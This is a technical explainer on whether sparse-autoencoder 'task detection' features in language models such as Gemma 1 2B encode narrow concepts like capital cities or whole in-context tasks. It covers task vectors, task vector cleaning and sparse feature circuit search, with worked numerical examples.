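# Do sparse autoencoder "task detector" features detect narrow concepts or encode whole tasks?

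## Background: sparse autoencoders, tasks in prompts and task vectors

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train to rewrite the internal activations of another network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature. A feature has an activation on every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The activation is zero on most tokens, and the feature "fires" where it is above zero. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network by breaking it into parts a person can understand. They appeal to researchers because many features seem to have a plain meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one feature that fires on Arabic script and another that fires on DNA sequences.

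Other features look more abstract. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) gave a language model prompts containing a few solved examples of a small task, such as naming a country's capital. They found features that fire on the token that completes an example, and called them task-detection features. It is hard to tell whether the name fits, partly because of how SAEs learn features and partly because of how researchers decide what a feature means.

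### From activations to features

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. The residual stream is the running sum, at each token position, of that initial vector and the outputs of all layers so far. Because each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the stream as a communication channel between layers.

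The residual stream at one token is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A single number in that list rarely has a clear meaning, and neither does a single neuron. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions.

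It has two halves. The encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder adds up the features' directions, each weighted by its activation:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + f_m(x) d_m + b_dec

Here x is the model's activation vector, x̂ is the reconstruction, and d₁ to d_m are the feature directions. W_enc, b_enc, b_dec and the directions are numbers that training sets. The dictionary size m is much larger than the length of x. The function σ switches weak features off. In the variant called JumpReLU it leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero, with a separate threshold for each feature. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of this kind to minimise

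‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction and the right-hand term penalises using many features. The constant λ sets the exchange rate between them. (Many SAEs penalise the sum of the activations instead of the count, to similar effect.)

An invented example illustrates the trade-off. Activations have two dimensions, and the dictionary contains "city" with direction (1, 0), "seat of government" with direction (0, 1), and "capital city" with direction (0.6, 0.8). The activation on the token "Paris" is (3, 4.5). If the encoder's weights equal the directions and all biases are zero, the encoder gives the three features values of 3, 4.5 and 5.4 before applying σ.

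With every threshold at 5, only "capital city" is active. The reconstruction is 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 4.32), with a squared error of 0.09, so the loss is 0.09 + λ. With thresholds of 2, 2 and 6, "city" and "seat of government" are active instead. They reconstruct the activation exactly, but the penalty applies to two features, so the loss is 2λ. At λ = 0.05 the pair of general features has the lower loss (0.10 against 0.14). At λ = 0.2 the single specific feature does (0.29 against 0.40). Whether a capital-city feature is active on this token therefore depends on λ, the penalty per active feature, even though the language model is the same in both cases.

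Real dictionaries are far larger. For the language model Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features, aiming for an average of 80 or 160 active at a time. Allowing 160 instead of 80 barely changed the share of the activations' variance that the SAE captured, but it generally improved the language model's predictions when the researchers replaced the real activations with reconstructions. A reconstruction can therefore look nearly complete by one measure and still lack something the model uses.

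*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that the SAE training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, which does not guarantee that the SAE recovers any particular structure in the model. The objective also does not reward features for being meaningful to people or account for how they affect the model's output. A feature's effect on the output can therefore serve as an independent check on any description of the feature.

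### Tasks given by example

In-context learning (ICL) is doing a task from examples given in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Given

hot → cold, big → small, fast →

a capable model continues with "slow", although nothing in the prompt mentions opposites. A prompt with a few solved examples like this is a few-shot prompt. The bare query "fast →" is a zero-shot prompt, and it leaves the task open: the continuation could be a translation, a synonym or a past tense.

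Such prompts have a regular structure, so researchers can sort their tokens by role. In the pair "hot → cold", "hot" is the input token, "→" is the arrow token and "cold" is the output token. Kharlapenko and colleagues put each pair on its own line, so a newline token ends each example; in the one-line version above, a comma does. When a word spans several tokens, they counted its last token as the input or output. They put the opening instruction ("Follow the pattern:") in its own category and grouped all remaining tokens in another.

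The roles matter because this kind of transformer processes text from left to right. At an arrow token, the answer has not yet appeared, so activations there can carry information about what to produce next. At an output token, the example is complete, so a feature that fires on "cold" may reflect the whole pair or only the word "cold", and we can't tell which from its position alone.

### Task vectors

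In 2023 two groups found that a single vector can replace the examples in a prompt. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, ran a model on a few examples followed by a dummy query, and copied the activation at the final arrow from an intermediate layer. They used a dummy query to keep information about the real query out of the vector. They then ran the model on the real query with no examples and replaced the activation at its arrow with the copied one.

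Across 18 tasks and several open models, patching in the task vector kept around 80 to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary ICL, while the bare query reached only 10 to 20%. The vector could also override the examples in a prompt. When the prompt demonstrated one task (give the next letter of the alphabet) but the patched-in vector was for another (convert to upper case), the model converted to upper case 77% of the time.

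In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) averaged the activation at the last token over many prompts for the same task, then added this mean to the activation on a zero-shot prompt. With this addition, the model GPT-J gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. A refined version, the function vector, worked much better. It sums the average outputs of a small set of attention heads (the components that move information between token positions). Over six tasks, GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy was 5.5% with nothing added, 9.5% with the plain average and 57.5% with the function vector. These figures count only queries that GPT-J answered correctly when given ten examples, so the function vector is still much less effective than the examples.

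Later work on SAE features mostly uses the averaging recipe, applied at the arrows. In symbols, if h(a) is the residual stream at arrow token a in some chosen layer, the task vector is

v = the mean of h(a) over the arrow tokens of many few-shot prompts for one task

and using it means changing h(a) to h(a) + v at the arrow of a zero-shot prompt. The layer makes a large difference. Kharlapenko and colleagues found the strongest effects in the middle of the stack and settled on layer 12 of the 18 in Gemma 1 2B, a small open model from Google.

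A vector extracted this way may not work well. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, proposed that a task vector has formed if performance with it is close to performance with the examples and better than performance without either. GPT-J's plain average, at 9.5%, hardly meets this criterion. Neither do the vectors in many of the small models that Yang and colleagues trained from scratch on artificial tasks, which were better than chance but often weak and mixed up with information about the query. The criterion leaves open whether a good task vector contains the mapping itself or just the kind of answer wanted.

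### How researchers read and test a feature

The usual way to find out what a feature means is to look at its maximum-activating examples, the passages from a large body of text on which its activation is highest. In a typical procedure, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, ran 2 million tokens of text through the model and kept 15 snippets for each feature, each with ten tokens on either side of the token where the feature fired. Ten snippets contained the feature's strongest activations, and the other five were sampled with a weighting towards strong activations. A person or a language model then reads such snippets and writes a label, a short description of what they share.

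Snippets chosen like this include no cases where the feature failed to fire, so, as Tian and colleagues point out, a feature whose examples are all harmful requests may still miss many harmful requests. They also over-represent the strongest activations, where features tend to look most specific. In Bricken and colleagues' study, for example, Arabic script made up 98% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature was strongly active, but only 25% of those on which it was barely active.

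A label can be checked by treating it as a prediction that the feature fires on everything the label covers and on nothing else. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, score such predictions with two fractions:

precision = (inputs that the label covers and on which the feature fires) / (inputs that the label covers)

recall = (inputs that the label covers and on which the feature fires) / (inputs on which the feature fires)

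*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives the example of a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Suppose a text has 100 instances of "stop", of which 12 follow "don't" and 8 follow "can't". The label "the word *stop*" covers all 20 firings, so its recall is 1, but it is too broad, which lowers its precision to 20/100 = 0.2. The label "the phrase *don't stop*" has a precision of 1, but it is too narrow, which lowers its recall to 12/20 = 0.6.

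(Some papers measure from the feature's side and use other words. What Bricken and colleagues call a feature's specificity, how often the context is present when the feature fires, corresponds to the label's recall. Their sensitivity corresponds to its precision.)

Labels that sound right can have low precision and recall. Huang and colleagues tested 300 labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and had itself scored highly. The labels' precision averaged 0.64 and their recall averaged 0.50. The same method applies to SAE features, but these numbers don't carry over because they were measured on neurons.

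Precision and recall describe only when a feature fires. Testing whether the model uses the feature requires intervening on it. Steering, one of two common interventions, adds the feature's direction, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the model's activations to see how the output changes. *Extracting SAE task features for ICL*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that adding a single task-related feature at the arrow of a zero-shot prompt recovered part of the task vector's effect, and only for related tasks.

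Ablation instead sets the feature's activation to zero, to see what the model does worse without it. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic feature in a short passage, the model got worse at predicting the tokens in Arabic script.

Ablating a feature should leave in place the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. In the "Paris" example, removing "capital city" should mean subtracting its contribution, (3.24, 4.32), from the real activation, which leaves the reconstruction error, (−0.24, 0.18). The SAE's reconstruction with the feature switched off is (0, 0), so running the model on that would remove the error too, and any damage could come from losing either one. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend the subtraction for this reason. They also warn that ablating a feature the model uses may change nothing if the model has a second route to the same answer.

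Someone labels a task-detection feature after looking at where it fires, and the label may be too broad or too narrow. The LessWrong post noted that a detector for the country-to-capital task also fires on capitals when the text mentions no country. Does such a feature track the task, or only something that usually accompanies it, such as a kind of answer or a particular word? What evidence would distinguish these possibilities?

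## What it could mean for a feature to detect a task

In the LessWrong post *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) found the capital detector, a feature in layer 11 of Gemma 1 2B, while looking for features that matter in the country-to-capital task.

They drew two conclusions from the capital detector firing on the capitals of various countries without any mention of those countries. The first is that some of the features they had classed as task detectors do not detect the exact task. The second is that task features often encode a task "in a broader sense", so the capital detector would stand for "predict the most appropriate capital in this context" and not just for predicting the capital of a given country. The two conclusions are compatible if the feature misses the exact task by being more general than it. But the feature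 may instead respond to capital cities as such, in which case it encodes less than the task, because it does not connect a city to a country.

### Five readings

The standard that Huang and colleagues apply to labels, firing on everything the label covers and on nothing else, can make such claims precise. (Words alone are often too vague for this. Their example is "years between 2000 and 2003", which may or may not include 2000 and 2003 themselves.) For the capital detector, each reading becomes a rule about the current token and the text before it:

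- On the entity reading, the feature fires when the token is one particular city, such as Paris.
- On the output-class reading, it fires when the token is any capital city, whatever comes before.
- On the relation reading, it fires when the token is a capital city and the text before it names the matching country.
- On the task-state reading, it fires when the context calls for a capital city, and the model uses the feature to produce one.
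- On the surface-cue reading, it fires on something that merely accompanies the task, such as an arrow just before the token.

Only the task-state reading has a clause about use. Where a feature fires can refute that reading but can't confirm it.

Researchers have reported features, or groups of features, that resemble several of these readings. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates features with a fixed meaning by describing a Paris feature that would be relevant whether a prompt asks for the capital of France or compares tourist destinations. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) reports groups of SAE features for individual countries and other groups for relations, both stable across prompts. The relation reading requires a feature to check a finished pair,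 and a relation group that is active when a prompt asks for a capital does not necessarily do that.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found features that do seem to depend on such a check. They asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a yes-or-no question about whether the colour of a banana is yellow. The model answered yes, and when they replaced "yellow" with "red" it answered no. A feature they labelled "plausible properties of things" was active for yellow and inactive for red, and one labelled "discordant statements" did the reverse. Both prompts had the same format and the same fruit, so only the match between fruit and colour could account for the difference.

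Kamath and colleagues traced these features to two sets of attention heads. One set attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and the other when they don't. Shifting the heads' input from "yellow" towards "red" was enough to flip the model's answer from yes to no. The counterpart for capitals would be a feature that activates on "Paris" in "France → Paris" but not on "Rome" in "France → Rome".

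A feature that detects a task might not help the model do it. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first worked out the colour of a banana and then compared it with the stated colour. They concluded that models have separate mechanisms for checking answers and for computing them. A feature could therefore activate on every correct country-capital pair in a prompt without helping the model name the next capital.

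### Inputs that separate the readings

The table gives each reading's prediction for the last word of an input. Each pair that begins with a country follows two correct pairs (Japan → Tokyo, Peru → Lima). The Eiffel Tower pair follows two landmarks in cities that are not capitals (Golden Gate Bridge → San Francisco, Space Needle → Seattle). The surface cue is an arrow just before the word. "Open" marks a case that the wording of the task-state reading leaves undecided.

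| Input | Entity (Paris) | Output class | Relation | Task state | Surface cue (arrow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France → Paris | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Kenya → Nairobi | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "the museums of Paris", in a travel article that never mentions France | yes | yes | no | open | no |
| "the embassies are in the capital, Paris", again without France | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
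| France → Rome | no | yes | no | open | yes |
| Eiffel Tower → Paris | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| France → Lyon | no | no | no | open | yes |
| spoon → cloud, in a list of random words | no | no | no | no | yes |

The open cells all come from the vagueness of the phrase "calls for". "The museums of" calls for a place, and a capital is one of many places that would fit. In "France → Rome" the context calls for a capital and the wrong capital follows, so a feature for "a capital belongs here" should fire and a feature for "the fitting capital" should not. In "France → Lyon" the context calls for a capital and no capital follows. A reading that leaves three of eight cells open is hard to refute, so an observation that fits it is weaker evidence than one that fits a reading with more definite predictions.

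The "Kenya → Nairobi" row rules out the entity reading but little else. The travel article separates a relation from an output class. The landmark list is better for separating an output class from a task state, because "Paris" is a capital there but the context requires only a city. If the detector fires on it as strongly as it does after "France →", that favours a plain capital-city concept. If the detector does not fire, the output-class reading is wrong.

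"France → Lyon" could provide the best evidence for a task state. If the feature fired on "Lyon" in the list of capitals, but not on "Lyon" in a travel article or on "cloud" in the random list, it would have to reflect what the earlier lines had set up, because Lyon is not a capital and the arrow alone would not be enough to activate the feature.

An ordinary few-shot prompt contains only the kinds of line in the top two rows. If the feature fires on a second capital, that rules out the entity reading. The other four readings all predict that it will fire on every line, so adding more lines can't distinguish them.

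Comparing prompts for different tasks can show that a feature isn't just detecting the arrow, which appears in all of them, but it can't distinguish a feature for the country-to-capital task from one for capital cities. Of the 23 tasks that Kharlapenko and colleagues used in their 2025 paper, only country-to-capital asks for capitals, so a feature that fired only on capitals would look specific to that task. Task-detection features put almost 97% of their activation on output tokens in these prompts, but this doesn't distinguish the two either, because the capitals are output tokens.

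In a comment on Kharlapenko and colleagues' 2024 post, Clément Dumas suggested a more useful comparison, using prompts in the same format but with random pairs. Dumas meant it for task vectors, but it also works for detectors. What it tests depends on what is randomized. Shuffling the capitals (France → Lima, Peru → Tokyo) keeps the arrows and the output class and breaks only the relation, while pairing random words keeps only the arrows. The second comparison alone could rule out a reaction to the format, but it wouldn't show whether the feature depends on which country precedes each capital.

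The arrow is also only one possible cue, and each cue needs its own column. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, a feature that Kharlapenko and colleagues list as a capital-prediction executor fires on the word "capital" in ordinary text.

### Two senses of "broad"

The phrase "in a broader sense" can mean that a feature fires on more inputs. A capital-city feature is broader in this way than a feature for correct country-capital pairs, because every correct pair ends in a capital, but capitals are often mentioned outside such pairs. The phrase can also mean that the feature helps carry out the task as a whole, whichever country the query names.

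The range of inputs a feature fires on doesn't determine how much of a task it can cause the model to perform. A feature for words that begin with a capital letter would fire on many inputs but might contribute nothing to naming capital cities, while a feature that fired only on one rare instruction could cause the model to perform the whole task.

Huang and colleagues make a matching distinction between information a model encodes and information it uses. To test for use, they record a unit's value while the model processes one input, then insert that value while it processes another. If the model uses a neuron to represent the year in "The year after 2023 is", inserting the neuron's value from a prompt about a different year should change the answer to match. They found no evidence that the model used the GPT-2 XL neurons to represent the concepts in their labels.

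In SAEs, too, what a feature fires on can differ from what it makes a model write. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave features two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most when read directly as a prediction. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are among those 20. The output score measures how much more likely those tokens become when the feature is amplified on a neutral prompt. Features rarely scored high on both. In the Gemma 2 models they studied, high input scores typically appeared in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third. Both scores were typically low in the layers between.

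Layer 11 of 18 falls in that middle band, if Gemma 1 follows the same pattern. A feature there may affect the output through later features rather than by promoting words directly. We can therefore learn little about the capital detector's role from the passages where it fires or the words its direction promotes.

### From firing without a country to encoding a task

The first step in the post's argument is sound. If the feature fires on capitals in passages that name no country, it doesn't require a country-capital pair, and the relation reading as defined above is wrong. Amending that reading to let the model supply the country itself, as it can by retrieving France from "Paris", would make it equivalent to the output-class reading. Every capital has a country the model could supply, so both readings would predict that the feature fires on every capital.

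The observation also rules out the entity reading, because the capitals belong to different countries. If the passages are ordinary prose, it counts against the arrow reading too. The output class and the task state remain. Kharlapenko and colleagues chose the latter when they paraphrased the feature as "predict the most appropriate capital in this context", but the observation doesn't favour either. It would help to know whether the passages resemble "the museums of Paris" or "the capital, Paris". If the feature fired on the second kind but not the first, it would be sensitive to what the context calls for, whereas if it fired equally on both, it would look like a concept of capital cities.

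The word "predict" raises a further difficulty, because a task-detection feature fires on the capital itself, after the model has predicted it. In the few-shot prompts of the 2025 paper, 0.0% of these features' activation fell on the arrows, where the model has to produce the next answer. If the capital detector influences a prediction, attention heads must first carry its information to a later arrow. Kharlapenko and colleagues have evidence for such a path, because ablating task-detection features made the matching task-execution features less active.

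Ablation shows that the model uses the detectors, which their firing patterns alone could not show. It doesn't establish what the capital detector represents. If the model works out the task by noticing that all the answers so far are capitals, it has to represent each answer as a capital, and ablating that representation would weaken whatever depends on it. A feature for the concept of a capital would therefore pass this test as easily as one that encodes the whole task.

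Steering has the same problem, since both readings can explain the result. In the 2024 post, Kharlapenko and colleagues gave the model a dummy example, "X → Y", and added detector features at "Y", which helped with the matching tasks. On the task-state reading, the feature represents the task of naming capitals. On the output-class reading, it makes "Y" look like a capital city, and the example then leads the model to output capitals.

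An example from Arad and colleagues makes the second account plausible. When they steered at high strength with a feature that fires on the word "primary", the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". The added feature acted like a word the model had just read.

Suppose the detector fires on "Rome" in the wrong pair "France → Rome". It may have correctly registered a capital or wrongly registered a correct pair. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria that Harding proposed for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. One is that the system uses the information to perform its task. Another is that the pattern must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property. The paper rejects this second criterion on the ground that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything.

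Even without the requirement, this input is worth running because the signal could be mistaken, and the two descriptions imply different behavior afterward. If the model then treats Rome as the capital of France, that fits a mistaken "correct pair" signal. If it keeps naming the right capital for each new country, "a capital, correctly registered" is the simpler description.

The post's last step is to generalize from one feature to what task features "often" do. It has some other support for this. For instance, its feature for putting verbs into the past tense fires before past-tense verbs in general, not only in present-past pairs. But Kharlapenko and colleagues add that their text sample may not have contained any such pairs. If it didn't, the sample couldn't show whether the feature fires on them, and the relation reading is less well tested than the examples suggest.

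### Whether "a capital fits here" is the whole task

The best argument for the plain-concept reading is that it explains the evidence with fewer assumptions. Kharlapenko and colleagues trained their Gemma 1 SAEs on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, which often mention capital cities but rarely contain columns of countries and capitals. A feature for capital cities would therefore be useful to the SAE even if the model never saw a few-shot prompt. Such a feature would explain why it fires without a country, why it appears specific to one task, and why ablation and steering have the effects they do. The task-state reading explains the same facts but adds a claim about context that none of them tests. On this view, "task detector" fairly describes what the feature does in a few-shot prompt, but the feature represents capital cities rather than the task.

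The reply is that this distinction may matter little in a model that predicts the next word. Suppose a list of countries and their capitals ends with "France →". The query supplies the country, and the model has already learned that the capital of France is Paris. It lacks only the kind of fact to give about France (its capital, its language, its currency). If the examples only need to indicate that a capital fits here, a feature that marks answers as capitals carries all the information needed from them. The feature then doesn't need to encode the country, because each query supplies it.

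This division of work has some experimental support. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found separate groups of features for "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals, and the "say a capital" group was largely unaffected. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with things that are not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento".

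*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) used the same two prompts to test which features carry over when the city changes. Features in early layers mostly did (64% transfer), while those that promote a particular answer were more specialised and appeared later, at layer 16.4 on average.

So a model can use "a capital fits here" as part of its computation, with the state as a separate input. This is only indirect support for the capital detector, because "say a capital" acts before the answer, as a task-execution feature does, while the detector fires on the answer itself. The Dallas prompt also contains the word "capital", whereas a few-shot prompt leaves the model to infer that a capital is wanted. Lindsey and colleagues also caution that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

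Whether the kind of answer is the whole task or half of it depends on how in-context learning works. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, build on a division into task recognition, which is identifying the set of possible answers, and task learning, which is picking up the mapping from inputs to answers. They looked for attention heads responsible for each. If a is a head's output at the last token and w(y) is the direction that makes the model say y, their two scores are

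recognition = the length of the part of a that lies in the space spanned by the w(y) of all possible answers

learning = the average of a · (w(correct) − w(wrong)) over the wrong answers, divided by the recognition score

In the capital task, a head with a high recognition score would push the model towards capitals in general, and one with a high learning score would favour Paris over Rome and Lima. Largely different heads scored highest on recognition and on learning, and ablating them had separable effects. "A capital fits here" corresponds to recognition alone. But most of the tasks in this study were classification tasks with a few fixed labels, such as judging whether a review is positive. A model may need the examples to learn what those labels mean, but it doesn't need examples to learn which country Paris is in.

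Kharlapenko and colleagues acknowledge that the existence of separate detection and execution features depends on the assumption that in-context learning classifies the task rather than learning it. If the model only has to choose among tasks it already knows, a simple clue such as the kind of answer is often enough to identify the task.

Detecting capital cities is not always enough to identify the task. Suppose the examples pair each country with the capital of a neighbour: Spain → Lisbon, Germany → Paris, Peru → Quito. The inputs are still countries and the answers are still capitals, so a capital-city feature would fire on every line, just as it would if each country were paired with its own capital. The model would need some other signal to avoid answering "Portugal →" with "Lisbon".

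Naming a country's own capital is an easy case for the reply, because the query and the kind of answer together nearly always determine the answer. Antonyms are a harder case. "Hot → cold" and "hot → warm" both end in a temperature adjective, so a feature that registered only the kind of answer could not distinguish the task of giving opposites from that of giving near-synonyms. Even if the capital task requires only the information that "a capital fits here", detectors for other tasks may need to encode more.

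## How task-detection and task-execution features were found

Before testing task features, Kharlapenko and colleagues had to find them among the thousands of features in each SAE. How they searched affects what their results can show. For example, searching only output tokens will find features that fire on those tokens.

The researchers worked with Gemma 1 2B and 23 tasks, most of them from Todd and colleagues' study of function vectors. The tasks include naming a country's capital or a person's profession, changing a verb's tense and translating single words. In three tasks they added, the model has to pick the first, second or last element of a four-element array. They trained SAEs on the residual stream and the attention output of each layer. They also trained transcoders, which are SAE-like networks that predict the output of a layer's MLP (its main component besides attention) from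 the MLP's input. They found execution features by decomposing task vectors and detection features by tracing which features affect the model's answers.

### Why task vectors decompose badly

Passing a task vector through an SAE's encoder is the obvious way to see which features it contains. In Gemma 1 2B, this gave more than ten active features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task. The vector the SAE rebuilt from them also reduced the model's loss (the negative log-probability of the correct answer) less than the original vector did. In earlier experiments with Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini, Kharlapenko and colleagues got about 100 active features, and the rebuilt vector had almost no effect for English-to-Spanish translation.

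Part of the trouble is that an SAE is trained to reconstruct single activations, whereas a task vector is an average of many. Suppose two features are active at every arrow, one for repeated patterns and one for "an antonym comes next". Another hundred features respond to particular words in the prompts, and each has an activation of 10 at one arrow in ten. A single arrow has about 12 active features. In the average, each of the hundred has a value of 1, so an encoder with low thresholds returns 102 active features. An encoder with thresholds above 1 would drop the hundred, but it could also drop a useful task feature that fired only occasionally.

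Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found a more extreme failure with a related kind of vector. They averaged the activations on answers that show a behaviour, then subtracted the average for answers that don't. The SAE decomposed the resulting vector almost exactly as it decomposed a vector of zeros. The strongest feature had an activation of 95 for one and 89 for the other. The subtraction had removed content that all activations share. The encoder's bias terms normally offset that content, and without it they activated features on their own. Subtraction also produces negative amounts of some features, which an SAE can't represent.

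Mayne and colleagues suggest that these problems may also explain the poor reconstructions of task vectors. Their explanation applies only loosely, because a plain average retains the shared content and doesn't require negative amounts. For task vectors, the presence of shared content seems to be the problem. In Phi-3, features for repeated patterns and features that fire on a large share of all text obscured the ones related to the task.

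Kharlapenko and colleagues tried replacing the encoder with inference-time optimisation, which looks for a small set of features that add up to something close to the vector. It could not keep the vector's effect with only a few features. This is unsurprising, because the method optimises for overall closeness to the vector and gives no extra weight to the parts that matter for the task.

### Task vector cleaning

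Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore stopped trying to match the task vector and optimised for its effect. Their method, task vector cleaning, has five steps:

1. Encode the task vector with the SAE, and use the activations as starting weights θ₁ to θ_m, one for each feature.
2. Build a vector from the weights: v(θ) = θ₁d₁ + … + θ_m d_m + b_dec.
3. Add v(θ) to the residual stream at the arrow in a batch of 24 zero-shot prompts, and measure the loss on the correct answers.
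4. Adjust the weights to reduce L(θ) = loss on the answers + λ × (|θ₁| + … + |θ_m|).
5. Repeat from step 2 until the number of active features has stayed the same for a set number of rounds.

The sum of absolute weights in step 4 is the L1 norm of θ, and λ sets the penalty per unit of weight. At λ = 0.01, a feature with a weight of 5 adds 0.05 to L(θ), so it keeps that weight only if it lowers the loss on the answers by more than 0.05.

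Kharlapenko and colleagues found that cleaning removed 50 to 80% of the active features across Gemma 1 2B, Phi-3 and two sizes of Gemma 2, while keeping the task vector's effect on the loss. The cleaned vector often worked better than the original. On layer 12 of Gemma 1 2B, 5 to 15 features remained for most tasks. Some of these, which the researchers named task-execution features, fire on examples of the task in ordinary text. They fire most strongly on the token just before the one that completes the task, such as "and" in "hot and cold".

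Cleaning keeps features that improve the answers, so we would expect the surviving features to improve them together. It is more informative that so few features are enough, and that many are recognisably connected to the task in ordinary text, even though the optimisation did not reward this connection. The method seems to depend on information already in the task vector, because it failed when the weights started from random values. The benefit also extended beyond the kind of prompt used for cleaning. When Kharlapenko and colleagues tested a vector for translating single words on whole sentences, the loss was 14.7 with the cleaned version and 18.1 with the original, although both are high.

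### The circuit search

Cleaning covers one layer and one kind of token at a time, and the researchers have to choose both in advance. For a wider search, Kharlapenko and colleagues adapted a method that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. A circuit in this sense is a set of features that together account for how a model does a task. The method ranks features by their indirect effect, which is the change in a measure m of the model's performance on an input x when a feature's activation goes from its actual value a to another value a′:

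IE = m(x, with a set to a′) − m(x)

Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effect from the gradient:

IE ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

For example, suppose a feature has an activation of 4, and the log-probability of the right answer rises by 0.3 for each unit of activation. Setting the feature to zero should change the log-probability by about (0 − 4) × 0.3 = −1.2. A single backward pass gives this rate of change, the gradient, for every feature.

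Marks and colleagues had applied the method to a model with 70 million parameters, on tasks such as choosing between "is" and "are". Gemma 1 2B has about 30 times as many parameters, and few-shot prompts are more complicated, so the method needed changes to work.

One change pooled tokens by their role in the prompt. The method combines a feature's effects at all the output tokens into one node in the circuit, and its effects at all the arrows into another. This favours features that are active on every example. In a list of ten capitals, a capital-city feature can have an effect at all ten output tokens, but a Paris feature can have an effect at only one.

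Pooling keeps inputs, arrows and outputs separate. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) found in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that distinguishing parts of a prompt by role gives a better trade-off between a circuit's size and how much it explains. But pooling merges the first example with the fifth, so it can't show whether the model processes each example separately.

When naming capitals, Gemma 2 2B, a closely related model, apparently does not process each example separately. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) blocked information from passing between examples. They let each output token receive information only from its own input, and the final arrow only from the outputs and the query. With these restrictions, the model kept at least 85% of its accuracy on three of five tasks, but less than 60% on country-to-capital and on capitalising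 words. Restoring some connections between examples, such as from one country to the next, brought accuracy with ten examples back to at least 90% of the full model's. So what the model represents at "Paris" in a list of capitals depends partly on the earlier pairs, which a plain concept of a capital city wouldn't need. But the extra information may well lie outside any capital-city feature.

Kharlapenko and colleagues also changed how they measured performance. They tried scoring only the last answer in the prompt, following Marks and colleagues' approach, but features relevant to the task often had strongly negative effects on the other pairs. They suspected that the gradients weakened on the way back through the prompt, or that mechanisms for copying earlier text mattered more for the last answer. They therefore measured the loss over all pairs except the first, where the model has not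 yet seen an example. SAE features are inactive most of the time, so the team removed them by setting them to zero instead of the average value Marks and colleagues had used.

To check a circuit C, they removed everything else and calculated its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the full model's performance and m(∅) is the performance with an empty circuit. If the full model gives the answers an average log-probability of −1 and the empty circuit gives −6, a circuit that reaches −3 has a faithfulness of 3/5 = 0.6. Circuits of 500 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.6 across the tasks. When the researchers restricted the ablation to layers 11 and 12, between 10 and 60 nodes were enough. Marks and colleagues had explained most of their smaller model's performance with fewer than 100 nodes.

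The search covered only layers 10 to 17, partly because the gradient estimates were poor in earlier layers. Earlier layers also mostly process individual tokens, and Kharlapenko and colleagues were looking for features specific to a task but not to a particular prompt. Excluding these layers made the search less likely to find features for single entities. For attention and MLP features, the estimates were adequate only in the last third of the model. The connections between layers 11 and 12 lie at the edge of that range, so direct ablation is better evidence for them than the circuit diagram is.

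### Detectors and the dummy pair

The features with large indirect effects included the task-detection features, which fire on output tokens and connect to execution features through attention and MLP features. Kharlapenko and colleagues could often recover the detection features by cleaning as well.

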